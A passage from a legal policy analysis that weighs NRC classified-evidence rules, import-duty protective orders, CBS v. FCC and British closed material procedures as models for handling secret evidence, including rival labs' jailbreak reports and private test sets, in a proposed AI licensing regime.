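This procedure gives a party more than the summary Congress gave American pilots, because the NRC's rule sets a demanding standard of detail and provides a hearing on the wording. Its weakness is that the applicant has to propose changes to a summary of a report it hasn't read. The applicant can ask which supplier the report refers to, but it can't know whether the summary leaves out the author's doubts about the source. The board has to notice such omissions, although any party can ask the Commission to assign an adviser on what the law allows the board to reveal.

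The board may postpone much of this procedure until it has heard all the other evidence, which may make the secret report unnecessary. But if any party lacks access to the report, the board can't postpone delivery of the unclassified statement.

### Who may read the original

Under section 2.905, a party with the required clearance may read classified evidence that bears on an issue in which it has an interest. Its lawyer and any other people it needs to prepare its case may also read the evidence if they are cleared. In a technical dispute, this lets an engineer read the file alongside the lawyer.

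A party can also ask for classified material that nobody has introduced, if it shows that it may need the material to prepare. The party must describe the subjects it wants to read about, name the people who need clearances and give reasons for each. An applicant could use such a request to look for a report that contradicts one already introduced.

The Commission may grant access to classified information only if it finds that access would not be "inimical to the common defense and security." If the information came from another agency, that agency can block access by objecting in writing, and neither the licensing board nor the Commission can overrule it.

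The second limit would affect AI cases far more than nuclear ones. An AI licensing agency would probably get much of its secret evidence from the NSA, whose director applies the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. If Congress copied section 2.905, the NSA could supply the decisive test result and then prevent even a cleared engineer from reading it. An agency that relies on another agency's evidence should face some consequence when that agency refuses access. Congress could, for instance, bar the evidence unless the board finds the unclassified statement adequate.

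### Giving less weight to unanswered evidence

Section 2.911 allows classified evidence into the record only if its relevance, materiality and competence are "clearly established" and leaving it out would prejudice a party or the public interest. If an interested party had no chance to read the evidence, Section 2.912 requires the board and the Commission to give it "such weight as is appropriate under the circumstances," taking into account that the party could not rebut it or challenge its source. At the end of the hearing, the board reviews the record again and removes any classified evidence it does not need.

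The reduced-weight rule is a compromise between the Al Haramain charity's proposed ban on undisclosed evidence and the D.C. Circuit's ready reliance on the secret file in *Jifry*. The NRC's judges may use a secret file, but they must treat the lack of a reply to it as a reason for doubt. A classified interview with a single unnamed informant should then count for much less than instrument readings, because cross-examination would have been more likely to change the judges' view of the informant than of the readings.

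The rule doesn't specify how much a board must discount the evidence. A board could write that it had considered the applicant's lack of access and then rely on the report just as heavily as before. The rule also doesn't specify whether a board can decide a case on discounted evidence alone, the question the D.C. Circuit left open in *People's Mojahedin*.

The burden of proof also limits how much the rule can help an applicant. In NRC licensing hearings, the applicant normally has to prove that it meets the requirements. Even if the board gives the staff's secret report little weight, the applicant may lose because its own evidence leaves the board unsure. In a hearing on an order suspending an existing license, the staff generally carry the burden, so the order could fail if the board discounts their main evidence. A developer whose model is already on sale would therefore get more from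 section 2.912 than one asking for a first license, much as it would from *Ralls*.

### Safeguards information and trade secrets

The NRC has separate rules for two kinds of unclassified secrets.

| Kind of information | Example | What a party's representative needs |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | The design of an enrichment machine | A security clearance and no objection from the agency that supplied the information |
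| Safeguards information | The positions of guards at a reactor | A fingerprint-based criminal history check, a finding that the person is trustworthy, and a need to know |
| Trade secrets and other proprietary material | A manufacturer's fuel design | Usually a protective order |

Congress created the category of safeguards information in 1980 for details of how companies protect reactors and nuclear material. The information is unclassified, but disclosing it without authorization can bring civil and criminal penalties. In a hearing, a person has a "need to know" if they need the particular information to argue or decide a specific contention and have the knowledge or training to use it. The NRC's staff or the company that produced the information first decides whether a person meets this test, and the presiding officer settles any dispute.

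Section 2.390 has long required a company that wants its proprietary material kept secret to support the request with a sworn statement. The NRC considers whether the company has kept the information confidential, whether the information is available from public sources and whether its release would cause substantial competitive harm. Even when a document is withheld from the public, the Commission can let opposing parties inspect it under a protective order, and the board can close the hearing while they discuss it.

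AI law has no equivalent of safeguards information. A list of prompts that get past a model's protections might be too dangerous to publish, but officials can't classify it unless the government owns, produces or controls it. Congress could create a similar category for such material. Access to safeguards information requires no security clearance and isn't formally limited to US citizens, so a rule modeled on it could let a developer's foreign engineers read the evidence.

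### The plutonium fuel at Catawba

A dispute over mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium as well as uranium, tested the rules on safeguards information. In February 2003 Duke Energy asked to use four mixed-oxide assemblies at its Catawba reactors in South Carolina. The plutonium came from the US weapons program, and a thief could in principle use it in a weapon again. The NRC therefore required much stronger security than for ordinary fuel, and Duke sought exemptions from some of those requirements. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League opposed the exemptions.

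The group's lawyer, Diane Curran, and its expert, the physicist Edwin Lyman, gained access to protected parts of Duke's security plans. The parties argued for much of 2004 over what else the two could read. The licensing board found that they needed some further security documents, but the Commission overruled it that October. To meet the Commission's need-to-know test, the information had to be indispensable to the group's case, not just useful. The board held a closed hearing on the security dispute in January 2005 and ruled in March, about two years after Duke applied.

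The case shows that outsiders can take part in a closed hearing on nuclear security. It also shows that a need to know is hard to prove, since the group had to explain why it could not do without documents it had never read. The judges who would hear the evidence thought the group needed more of it than the Commission allowed. Their view deserved some deference because they had to resolve the technical dispute.

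The new deadlines leave less time for such arguments. Before the 2026 revision, NRC hearing notices gave the staff up to 180 days to complete a background check for safeguards information. If the NRC keeps that limit, a check could take longer than the 147 to 162 days the agency now plans for an entire case on its fastest track. According to Gayed, boards can extend decision deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances," and it isn't clear that waiting for a background check would qualify.

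### The closed hearing at Diablo Canyon

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the NRC could refuse to hold a closed hearing. The Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group, opposed a storage site for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They wanted the NRC to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the site. In 2006, the Ninth Circuit had ruled that the agency's blanket refusal to consider terrorism was unreasonable.

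NRC staff then wrote a supplementary environmental assessment. They concluded that even a severe plausible attack would probably expose the nearest resident to less than 5 rem of radiation, the NRC's normal annual limit for a nuclear worker. The staff withheld the attack scenarios and much of the analysis behind that figure. The group asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could read and dispute the withheld material, but the Commission refused.

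The request had a precedent. Around 1980 the NRC had let representatives of the same group read relevant parts of Diablo Canyon's security plan under a protective order and held a closed hearing on it. But the Ninth Circuit held that neither the National Environmental Policy Act nor the Atomic Energy Act required the agency to do this again. Under Supreme Court precedent, the public's right to documents in an environmental review extends no further than the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts many sensitive records. The Atomic Energy Act gives people affected by a license a right to a hearing, but the court did not read that right to include a closed hearing on sensitive information.

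The ruling makes the NRC's procedures look less dependable than their text suggests, because an agency can have a workable way to share secrets and still decline to use it. This matters most for outsiders such as rival companies and citizens' groups, who would also be refused access to a secret evaluation of an AI model unless the licensing statute gave them a right to see it.

The ruling is much weaker authority against a developer whose license the agency has denied. The Mothers for Peace relied on statutory rights to take part in someone else's case, and the government had taken no property from them. A developer in California would rely on *Al Haramain*, which the same court decided a year later, and argue that losing permission to sell its model is like having its assets frozen.

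### What would work for AI

The NRC's judges are one of the best reasons to copy its system. The NRC describes its licensing boards as independent bodies with legal and technical expertise. A board for AI cases could include people who have run model evaluations themselves. These members would be more likely than a generalist judge to ask whether the testers used the released version of a model, even if the developer could not read the file and raise the question itself.

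The rules on unclassified statements would also be easy to apply to AI licensing. They could require an AI agency to state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on and how often an attack succeeded, while letting it keep the attack itself secret. If the agency refused to name the version, a board could exclude the test as not clearly relevant to the model in the application, or admit it and give it little weight.

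Giving cleared people access to the evidence would transfer less well to AI licensing. A company that applies to enrich uranium usually employs engineers who already hold clearances, because they can't lawfully work with the classified designs otherwise. In nuclear cases, the applicant also tends to be the source of the secrets, and the party without access is usually an opponent of the license. If the government denied an AI license, it would hold most of the classified evidence, and the people who built the model might have no clearances.

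Many AI company employees might be unable to get a security clearance, because Executive Order 12968 generally limits clearances to US citizens, with narrow exceptions. AI developers employ enough foreign nationals that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5 in June 2026. A developer could send a cleared American engineer to read the classified file, but the engineer could not ask a foreign colleague who designed the safeguard whether the test made sense. Nuclear licensing may also see more of this problem. Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* reports that in April 2026 the NRC moved to exempt companies from India and the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, from its limits on foreign ownership of reactors.

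Clearances are also slow. Section 2.909 lets a board suspend a hearing for up to 100 days while people obtain them, or longer if all parties consent or the board finds that further delay would not be against the public interest. The 100 days may not be enough, since Top Secret clearances for contractors have often taken more than six months in recent years. A nuclear applicant can bear such a delay more easily than an AI applicant. The NRC (2026) took 16 months to review a laser enrichment plant in Kentucky, finishing two months early, so a 100-day pause would have added about a fifth to the review.

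A 100-day wait is more than five times as long as the June controls on Fable 5 lasted, and more than twice the maximum length of a provisional order under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The developer might have replaced the model before its engineer could read why the government had stopped it. An AI statute should therefore say whether a suspension stays in force while the developer waits. If the suspension stays in force, the agency has little reason to hurry the clearances.

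Cost is a smaller obstacle. The NRC may charge a reasonable amount for a clearance, and a full background investigation costs the government several thousand dollars. That is small next to the work of a contested proceeding. Gayed reports that the agency expects an applicant to spend about 3,025 hours on one under the new rules, down from 3,925. But the NRC must end clearances granted for a case when that case concludes. Under the same rule, a developer that releases several models a year would need new clearances each time, so an AI agency should clear a few engineers and outside experts in advance and keep their clearances active between cases.

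## Trade secrets and protective orders in merger and import-duty cases

Slow security clearances are a major obstacle to sharing classified evidence in a licensing hearing, but lawyers and experts don't need a clearance to read trade secrets. In disputes over import duties, the US government routinely shows competitors' confidential costs and prices to a company's outside lawyers and economists, often within days, while the company itself receives only a summary. An AI agency could do the same with a rival lab's report or a private evaluator's test questions. It would have to rely more on technical experts and protect more tightly against leaks, because a leaked method of attack can do more harm than a leaked price.

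### What the government may do with a developer's own data

A developer that applies for a license would probably have to describe its training methods and safeguards. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose such information unless "authorized by law." Under *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), an agency's own regulation can supply that authority, but only if it rests on a power that Congress delegated and the agency followed the proper rulemaking procedure. The White House's unpublished testing framework would almost certainly not meet these conditions.

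Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the public, along with commercial or financial information "obtained from a person" that is privileged or confidential. For decades the appeals courts asked mainly whether release would substantially harm the company's competitive position, as Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* explains. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019, in a case about grocery stores' food-stamp sales. Information is now confidential at least when its owner actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

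The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) notes that the change could make some companies more willing to supply information. An AI agency that wants candid safety reports should therefore promise confidentiality in writing. That promise would not cover all of the government's own test of a model, because exemption 4 applies to information obtained "from a person" and so protects only the parts of the test that would reveal what the developer supplied.

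In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court considered when the government must pay for using or releasing a company's data. To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental studies that had cost it more than $23.6 million. The law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use those studies to assess competitors' products and release many of them to the public. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without compensation.

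The Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property if state law recognizes them as property. Whether the EPA had to pay depended on the protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each study.

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Must the government pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing specific about these studies | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for studies that Monsanto marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the EPA breaks the promise and arbitration does not make up the loss |
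| From October 1, 1978 | Exclusive use for a limited time, with disclosure of most safety data | No |

The Trade Secrets Act did not help Monsanto with its earliest studies, because the Act punishes unauthorized disclosure but does not guarantee secrecy to the company that submits the data. Monsanto submitted the latest studies knowing the terms, which it accepted in exchange for permission to sell. Even for studies from the middle period, it could sue only for money and could not stop the EPA from using them.

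Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest studies. She thought publishing them would be a taking, but the EPA's internal use of them needed more fact-finding. The distinction makes sense for AI because a developer loses much more when an agency publishes a safeguard's design than when the agency's staff read it.

Congress could attach similar terms to an AI license if they served a legitimate purpose. A developer objecting to them would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of the growers' crop. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about a license to sell dangerous chemicals. A model that can help make a weapon seems closer to those chemicals than to raisins, so *Horne* better supports a developer whose model does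 nothing unusual.

The 1978 pesticide law also separates safety results from manufacturing methods. The EPA may give qualified requesters the health and safety studies, but it must normally withhold manufacturing processes. An AI law could similarly publish test scores and keep training methods secret. Some information would be hard to sort this way, because a detailed account of how a safeguard fails is a safety result that attackers could also use to plan an attack.

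Under *Monsanto*, an AI agency could also generally use one lab's confidential research when reviewing a competitor's model, unless it had promised not to. The agency would then have to decide how much of that research to show the competitor.

### How import-duty cases share a competitor's figures

American producers can ask for extra duties on imports that foreign companies sell below fair value or with subsidies. The Commerce Department decides whether the dumping or subsidy exists, and the US International Trade Commission decides whether the imports injure an American industry. Much of the evidence consists of prices, costs and customer lists that each side wants to keep from the other.

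The United States Code's *Access to information* (19 U.S.C. 1677f) sets the basic rules for confidential data in import-duty cases. A company that wants its data kept secret must supply a public summary that gives "a reasonable understanding of the substance," or explain why it cannot. It must also either agree to release the data under an administrative protective order or state that the data are of a type that the agency should not release this way. If another party applies, the agencies must release the data under such an order, except for privileged information, classified information and specific material for which there is a "clear and compelling need" for secrecy. Some special rules apply to customer names.

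If Commerce decides that the other side should have a company's data and the company still refuses to share it, Commerce must return the data and ignore it. A company therefore can't use secret data against a competitor while hiding it from the competitor's lawyers.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Establishing business proprietary treatment of information* sets the rules on summaries. A company puts single brackets around data the other side's representatives may see, and double brackets around data it wants to withhold even from them. In the public version, it can usually replace a confidential number with one within 10 percent of the true figure. Commerce rejects a submission that breaks these rules and gives the company two business days to correct it.

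Commerce issues the protective order within two business days of a petition and normally admits a qualified applicant within five days of the application, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access to business proprietary information*. Each party can generally have no more than two independent representatives.

The Trade Commission's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), lets a party's attorneys see sensitive information, along with consultants and experts who work under an attorney's direction. It excludes anyone involved in "competitive decisionmaking," such as a lawyer who advises the client on pricing or product design in light of similar information about a competitor. The aim is to keep sensitive information from company representatives, according to *Legal Underpinnings* (2025), a law review article. In *U.S. Steel Corp. v. United States* (1984), the Federal Circuit,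 which hears appeals in these cases, held that a court may not exclude a lawyer merely for being a company employee. But outside counsel can more easily show they have no part in business decisions.

Lawyers who sign the protective order see the actual figures but may not share them with their clients. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of business proprietary information* limits their use of the figures to that proceeding and some closely related ones.

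Agencies can still mark too much as confidential. The Trade Commission used to treat every answer to its questionnaires as confidential, even if the company had not asked it to. In *In re United States* (2026), a case about fertilizer from Morocco and Russia, the Federal Circuit held that this practice conflicted with the statute. The trial court had reviewed a list of disputed redactions and found that only one item deserved protection. Most of the others were already public, too general to reveal any company's operations, or out of date. If Congress modeled an AI law on this statute, an agency could not mark a whole evaluation as confidential just because a private company wrote it.

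Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public, business proprietary, privileged, and classified information*, Commerce withholds classified information even from lawyers who have signed a protective order. An AI agency would therefore need to separate intelligence from trade secrets before it could use Commerce's protective-order system.

### Large penalties and small ones

A leak can bring severe penalties. The Trade Commission can bar a lawyer or expert, along with their partners and employer, from practicing before it for up to seven years, and can refer the case to a federal prosecutor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sanctions* lets Commerce strike the offender's arguments from the record, end the proceeding or revoke an existing duty order, so a client could lose the whole case because its lawyer was careless.

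In practice the penalties are mild. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2024) describes four breaches from fiscal 2024, and the heaviest sanction for any of them was a private letter of reprimand. In one case, lawyers filed a brief with confidential data in a footnote, then replaced it with a version that hid the data but let readers recover it. The replacement stayed online for six days, and one firm sent it to five of its client's employees. In another, an economic consultant handed out a slide with confidential prices at two meetings and then displayed it on a large screen at a public hearing.

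The Trade Commission considered all four breaches accidental, and mild penalties encourage people to report their mistakes. But an AI agency should not copy the physical arrangements that made these mistakes easy. A competitor's price loses value within a few years, whereas anyone who sees a working jailbreak can use it the same day. Lawyers and experts could read evidence like jailbreaks on the agency's computers, without taking copies, and the agency could check their notes and briefs before they left the building.

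### The contracts in CBS v. FCC

Import-duty law requires disclosure under a protective order in most cases. Where no statute requires it, an agency may have to justify the disclosure, as the FCC learned in 2014 when it reviewed two mergers, one between AT&T and DirecTV and the other involving Comcast, Time Warner Cable and Charter. The FCC asked these companies for their contracts with television programmers and planned to let outsiders who were commenting on the mergers read the contracts.

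CBS, Disney and other programmers objected. They wanted the FCC to read the contracts but feared that a competitor such as Fox would learn what Disney charged for the sports channel ESPN. The FCC's order limited access to outside lawyers and consultants who took no part in competitive decisions. The programmers then objected to all 266 requests for access. To avoid a long delay, the FCC's Media Bureau changed the order so that people could see the contracts five business days after the bureau rejected an objection, even if no court had ruled.

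In the D.C. Circuit's *CBS Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2015), Judge David Tatel struck down the order. He read the FCC's own confidentiality policy as requiring it to explain three things:

- why disclosure was in the public interest;
- why the benefits outweighed the harm;
- why the information was a "necessary link in a chain of evidence" that would resolve an issue before the agency.

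The FCC easily met the first two. Outsiders might notice something in the contracts that officials had missed, and the limits on access made the risk to the programmers look minimal. But the FCC had shown only that the contracts were relevant, or even central, not that they were necessary. Tatel relied on *Qwest v. FCC* (2000), where the same court had stopped the FCC from releasing a telephone company's raw audit data. There, commenters might have been able to judge the audit method from hypothetical examples or combined figures. The FCC had not explained why something similar would not work for the contracts.

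Tatel also faulted the five-day rule because the FCC had always let companies go to court before it disclosed their secrets and had not properly explained the change. A court cannot make information secret again after a competitor's lawyers have read it.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group, worried about the necessity test because it is hard to show that information is necessary without having read it. The test also had a short life at the FCC. Tatel had based it largely on the FCC's own policy and told the agency that it could change that policy. That September, the FCC again allowed the release of confidential contracts that were merely "relevant," this time in its review of a Charter merger, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *In the Matter of Applications of Charter Communications Inc., et al* (2015). (The foundation opposed the release.)

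A developer facing a license denial would have a stronger claim to see confidential evidence than the people who wanted to comment on the mergers. Those commenters were helping the FCC judge someone else's application, and the FCC could decide it without their help. If an AI agency denies a license because of a rival's report, it can hardly say that the report is unnecessary to its decision. The developer can also argue that *Ralls* requires disclosure of unclassified evidence, and that a disclosure the Constitution requires is "authorized by law" under the Trade Secrets Act. A court could use a protective order to respect both the developer's claim to see the report and the rival's claim to keep it confidential.

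### A rival's report of a flaw

Suppose a rival lab finds a jailbreak, as Amazon reportedly did with Fable 5, and an agency suspends the model because of it. The rival's report contains the prompts that got past the safeguards and describes the software that generated them. The rival may treat both as trade secrets.

Under the necessity test in *CBS*, the case for disclosing the prompts is much stronger than the case for disclosing the software. The suspension depends on whether the prompts work, and the developer's representatives cannot test that without them. How the rival found the prompts usually does not matter, because the agency can run them itself. Disclosing the software would become necessary only if the agency relied on a claim about it, for example that an ordinary user could find the same flaw in an afternoon.

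Import-duty rules would also require a public summary. If the prompts worked in 62 of 100 attempts, the rival could report any figure from 56 to 68, along with the model version and the kind of answer the prompts unlocked. The developer could use the summary to argue that the flaw was minor or that other models shared it, but not to fix the flaw.

An ordinary protective order would make this worse, because it lets lawyers and experts use the evidence only in the proceeding. They could study the jailbreak for weeks without being allowed to tell the engineers who could repair it. An AI agency should write an exception that lets the developer receive the prompts for repairs. The rival has little legitimate interest in keeping the developer's product unsafe, though it may reasonably ask for a short delay if the same prompts work on its own model.

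The rule that Commerce must ignore data a company refuses to share would also be risky for AI, because an agency can't responsibly ignore a credible warning that a model helps people attack hospitals. The agency could instead treat the warning as a tip, test the model itself and base its decision on the results. The rival that gave the warning would keep its secret, and the developer could respond to the government's evidence.

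### A private evaluator's test questions

With a test set, the agency has to worry about the developer as well as its competitors, because the developer could train its model on the questions. If the questions leaked, the evaluator would also lose a product that it sells to other customers. Even an honest developer might prefer not to see the questions, because its next good score would look suspicious if it had.

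The developer does not need the questions to make many of its arguments. One possible division of the evidence would be:

| Evidence | Developer | Outside lawyers and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested, safeguards in place, number of tasks, score and pass mark | Yes | Yes |
| A small sample of questions that the evaluator will not use again | Yes | Yes |
| All questions, the model's answers and the scoring program | No | Yes, on the agency's computers |
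| The evaluator's unused questions and work for other customers | No | Only if the agency relied on them |

Commerce requires a public summary of at least a representative 1 percent of a large set of numbers, which offers a rough guide to the size of the sample. For a test with 2,000 questions, that would be 20. The evaluator would have to replace the disclosed questions, but the developer could see whether the questions measured what the agency said they did. A sample can mislead if the evaluator picks the best questions, so the outside expert should choose or at least check it.

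The evaluator might go to court before the agency disclosed anything, as the programmers did in *CBS*. The D.C. Circuit paused disclosure of the contracts for more than five months while it considered that case. The delay did little damage because the FCC could keep reviewing the mergers. In an AI case, the model might be off the market throughout, and the developer would lose revenue. An agency should avoid this by requiring evaluators to agree in their contracts, before they run any tests, to disclosure under a protective order.

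### Why the lawyers need a technical expert

Much of the specialized evidence in import-duty cases consists of prices and costs, and economists can repeat the calculations. An AI evaluation is harder to judge from a written report. A lawyer might read that a model completed 14 of 20 attacks without realizing that the testers gave it 50 attempts at each and counted only the best one. That may be a reasonable measure of what a determined attacker could achieve, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get a dangerous answer.

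As with classified evidence, the lawyer can't ask the client's engineers about the protected details. A general question might be safe, such as how the model behaves when its safety filter responds slowly, but a more specific one would reveal what the test was designed to detect. An outside expert has less need to ask the engineers, because the expert can read the full transcripts, check the scoring program and rerun a disputed task on the version that customers used.

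American agencies already admit experts of this kind. The Trade Commission holds consultants individually responsible for protecting the data, even when they work under a lawyer. It also hears separate cases on unfair import practices, many of which concern patents. According to the Commission, technical experts in those cases sign the protective order, and the company that supplied the information can object to a particular expert. A similar right to object would be useful in AI cases if the agency ruled on objections within a few days.

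Finding suitable experts would be harder. Many of the people who know how to attack or test advanced models work for the leading labs, consult for them or may soon join them. The Trade Commission's ban on competitive decisionmaking covers both present and "likely future" relationships, so a strict reading could exclude much of the field, but a loose one would be risky for the companies that supply the evidence. In the FCC dispute, broadcasters similarly argued that outside lawyers might later become company lawyers and would find it hard to "unknow" the contracts, according to Next TV's *NAB To Court*.

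The worry is stronger for an engineer, who could use the knowledge to design a model that passes the test. University researchers and staff of other evaluators are the most obvious candidates. An agency could also bar experts from building safeguards for the developer for about a year after the case. That would be a sacrifice for some of them, and the developer would probably have to compensate them.

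### When the source is a competitor

A rival lab gains customers when an agency takes a competing model off the market, so it has a reason to exaggerate or leave things out when it reports on that model. The added risk of error counts under the Mathews test and gives the developer a stronger claim to see a rival's report than a similar one from a neutral tester.

The rival's motive matters more for some claims than others. If the agency can run the rival's prompts and get the same dangerous answers, it matters little who found them. The rival's judgment of how serious the flaw is, or how hard it would be to fix, deserves more suspicion, as does a report that covers only one company's model. A rival could describe every attack accurately but omit that its own model failed in the same way. The developer's expert would probably check for this, but the agency might not.

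This conflict of interest is expected in import-duty cases. An American producer that asks for duties usually competes with the importers who would pay them, and each side's lawyers can examine the other's figures. Commerce's rules let a company keep the names of its sources out of the public version of its filing, but the other side's representatives can normally learn them under the protective order. An AI developer's outside lawyers should at least be able to learn which lab wrote the report, since they need to know the source to argue that it was biased.

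More disclosure could discourage some companies from reporting flaws. A rival that wants a competitor suspended still has a strong reason to report, especially if the protective order covers its methods. An independent evaluator has less to gain and may refuse government work that risks exposing its test set. The agency should therefore protect the evaluator's questions more closely than the rival's prompts.

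## British special advocates and the minimum that must be disclosed

A protective order lets a company's outside lawyers read a rival's secrets. For national security evidence, British courts use a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded party in closed hearings but does not take instructions from that party. When someone's liberty is at stake, the government must also tell that person enough about the allegations to answer them. A company in a dispute with a regulator may get less. LetterOne, an investment group that the government forced to sell a broadband company, received summaries of the main official assessments only after it sued.

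### How a closed material procedure runs

British courts need specific authority from Parliament before they can rely on evidence that one side may not see, as Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court clarifies use of closed material procedure* explains. The government had been settling damages claims that it could not defend without revealing secrets, so Parliament supplied that authority for civil cases in the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. A case normally goes through these steps:

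1. The government asks the judge to allow closed evidence. The judge must find that a party would otherwise have to disclose sensitive material, and that a closed procedure serves the fair and effective administration of justice.
2. A government law officer, usually the Attorney General, appoints the special advocate, who can still talk freely with the excluded party.
3. The government gives the closed evidence to the court and the special advocate. From then on, the special advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the party or its lawyers. They may write to the special advocate, who may only acknowledge the letter.
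4. The special advocate argues for more disclosure. The judge decides what the government may withhold and considers ordering a summary, which British lawyers call a gist.
5. The party's own lawyers argue the case in open court. The special advocate argues it in the closed hearing and may question witnesses there. The judge often writes one open judgment and one closed one.

Judge Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office*, described how the choice of special advocate has changed. Some early detainees refused to cooperate with their advocates because the law officers who appointed the advocates also advised the ministers responsible for the detentions. Since a parliamentary inquiry in 2005, excluded parties have almost always chosen their own advocate from a list of cleared lawyers. But the advocate still has no duty to follow the party's wishes, unlike American cleared counsel, who work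 for the client.

In a dispute over an AI model, a special advocate, like cleared counsel, could not take secret details to the client's engineers. Talking to the engineers before reading the file would help only a little, because the advocate would not yet know which test mattered. The government can oppose a later request to consult them, and making the request reveals the advocate's concerns.

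Negotiating with the government can secure partial disclosure of closed material. In the High Court's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026), special advocates for Afghan families reached an agreement that turned some closed material into open gists. The judge then refused to order further disclosure. Where the 2013 Act applies, a court cannot order disclosure that it thinks would damage national security, according to Solicitor News' *High Court rejects further Green Hearings disclosure*.

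A closed material procedure can start quickly, but reaching a judgment takes much longer. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) lists three companies' challenges to orders under Britain's investment-screening law. In FTDI Holding's challenge, the government applied on December 12, 2024, and the court allowed closed evidence four days later. LetterOne waited 19 months from the government's application to the High Court's judgment.

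### The minimum in A v United Kingdom and AF (No 3)

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport and believed it could not put on trial. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that special advocates could make the detainees' hearings fair only if each detainee had enough information to give the advocate effective instructions.

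The test depends on how specific the open allegations are. If the government says a man attended a training camp at a certain place on certain dates, he can offer an alibi even if he never learns who reported him. The government accused two of the detainees of raising money for terrorists. It showed them evidence about the money but withheld the evidence connecting it to terrorism. The court found that they could not effectively challenge the case against them, because that connection was the point in dispute.

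An AI agency could make the same mistake by disclosing that a model can find software flaws, which its developer already knows, while withholding all the evidence that attackers can get past its safeguards.

Four months later, Britain's highest court, then the House of Lords, applied the rule to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without a criminal trial. In *AF (No 3)*, nine judges held that a suspect must receive the essential allegations, though not every detail or all the supporting evidence. According to UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others*, a hearing is unfair if the open case contains only general assertions and the decision rests "solely, or to a decisive degree" on closed material. Law Gazette's *Closed material* notes that the government may still be able to protect its sources.

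British judges had previously accepted that closed evidence might be so strong that no answer to it could change the outcome. The House of Lords abandoned that exception in *AF (No 3)*, because a judge who has heard only one side can't safely assume that the other has nothing to add. In the United States, the Al Haramain charity lost on almost exactly the reasoning that the Lords rejected.

The minimum can force the government to either disclose a secret or lift a restriction. Lord Hoffmann joined the decision reluctantly because he thought the Strasbourg court's ruling was wrong and might have destroyed the control order system. His concern was reasonable, since the Home Secretary later revoked the orders in these cases rather than disclose more, and a judge could not have ruled out that some of the suspects were dangerous. An AI agency bound by the same rule might have to let a model stay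 on sale because the agency could not safely describe the evidence against the model.

### Tariq, Bank Mellat and the limits of the minimum

Kashif Tariq was an immigration officer who lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation. The Home Office did not suggest that he was involved. He sued for race and religious discrimination, and the government relied on closed evidence to explain its decision. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the Supreme Court held, with one dissent, that he had no absolute right to a gist of that evidence. The majority reasoned that his liberty was not at stake and that the special advocate and the judge offered enough protection in an employment case. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint in 2018.

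The legal position of a company that loses a license is somewhere between that of a man under curfew and that of an employee seeking damages. The closest case to the company's is *Bank Mellat*. In 2009 the Treasury barred Britain's financial sector from dealing with the Iranian bank, which it linked to Iran's nuclear program. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that the bank must receive enough information to refute the essential allegations, not merely deny them. A developer whose main product the government had shut down would cite that ruling, while the government would cite *Tariq*. Judges still have to settle whether this minimum applies in particular kinds of cases. Jay (2023), in *Amanat Ullah v National Crime Agency*, considered the question as a preliminary issue in a lawsuit against a law enforcement agency.

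The Supreme Court held its first closed hearing in *Bank Mellat* in 2013. The Treasury's lawyers had urged the justices to read the lower court's closed judgment, but the justices found nothing in it that affected their decision. Lord Neuberger, the court's president, criticized the request and told lawyers to justify any future request carefully. Lord Hope had opposed holding the closed hearing.

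Bank Mellat won in the main judgment. A majority found it irrational and disproportionate to single out the bank when other Iranian banks posed similar risks. The Treasury had also acted unfairly by giving the bank no chance to respond beforehand. The Treasury had disclosed a gist of its case during the lawsuit, and Lord Sumption saw no reason why it would have been harder to disclose the same material before making its decision.

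### LetterOne and the broadband company

LetterOne tried to use that reasoning against an order to sell its broadband business, Upp. LetterOne's founders were Russian businessmen, some of whom Britain sanctioned in 2022. In January 2021 the group had paid £100 for the dormant company that became Upp, which then began building a fiber network in eastern England. An official had told LetterOne beforehand that she "could not imagine" the government intervening, according to *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (Singh, 2025).

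The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets ministers review takeovers, including those of AI companies, and reverse any that threaten national security. It applied retroactively to LetterOne's purchase, which the government called in for review in May 2022 with a notice that gave almost no reasons.

An October letter explained that the risk came from Upp's ultimate owners and its growing network, and listed possible remedies, from restrictions on information to a forced sale. LetterOne made three sets of written submissions and met officials twice by video. It offered audits and other controls, but on December 19 the minister ordered it to sell all of Upp.

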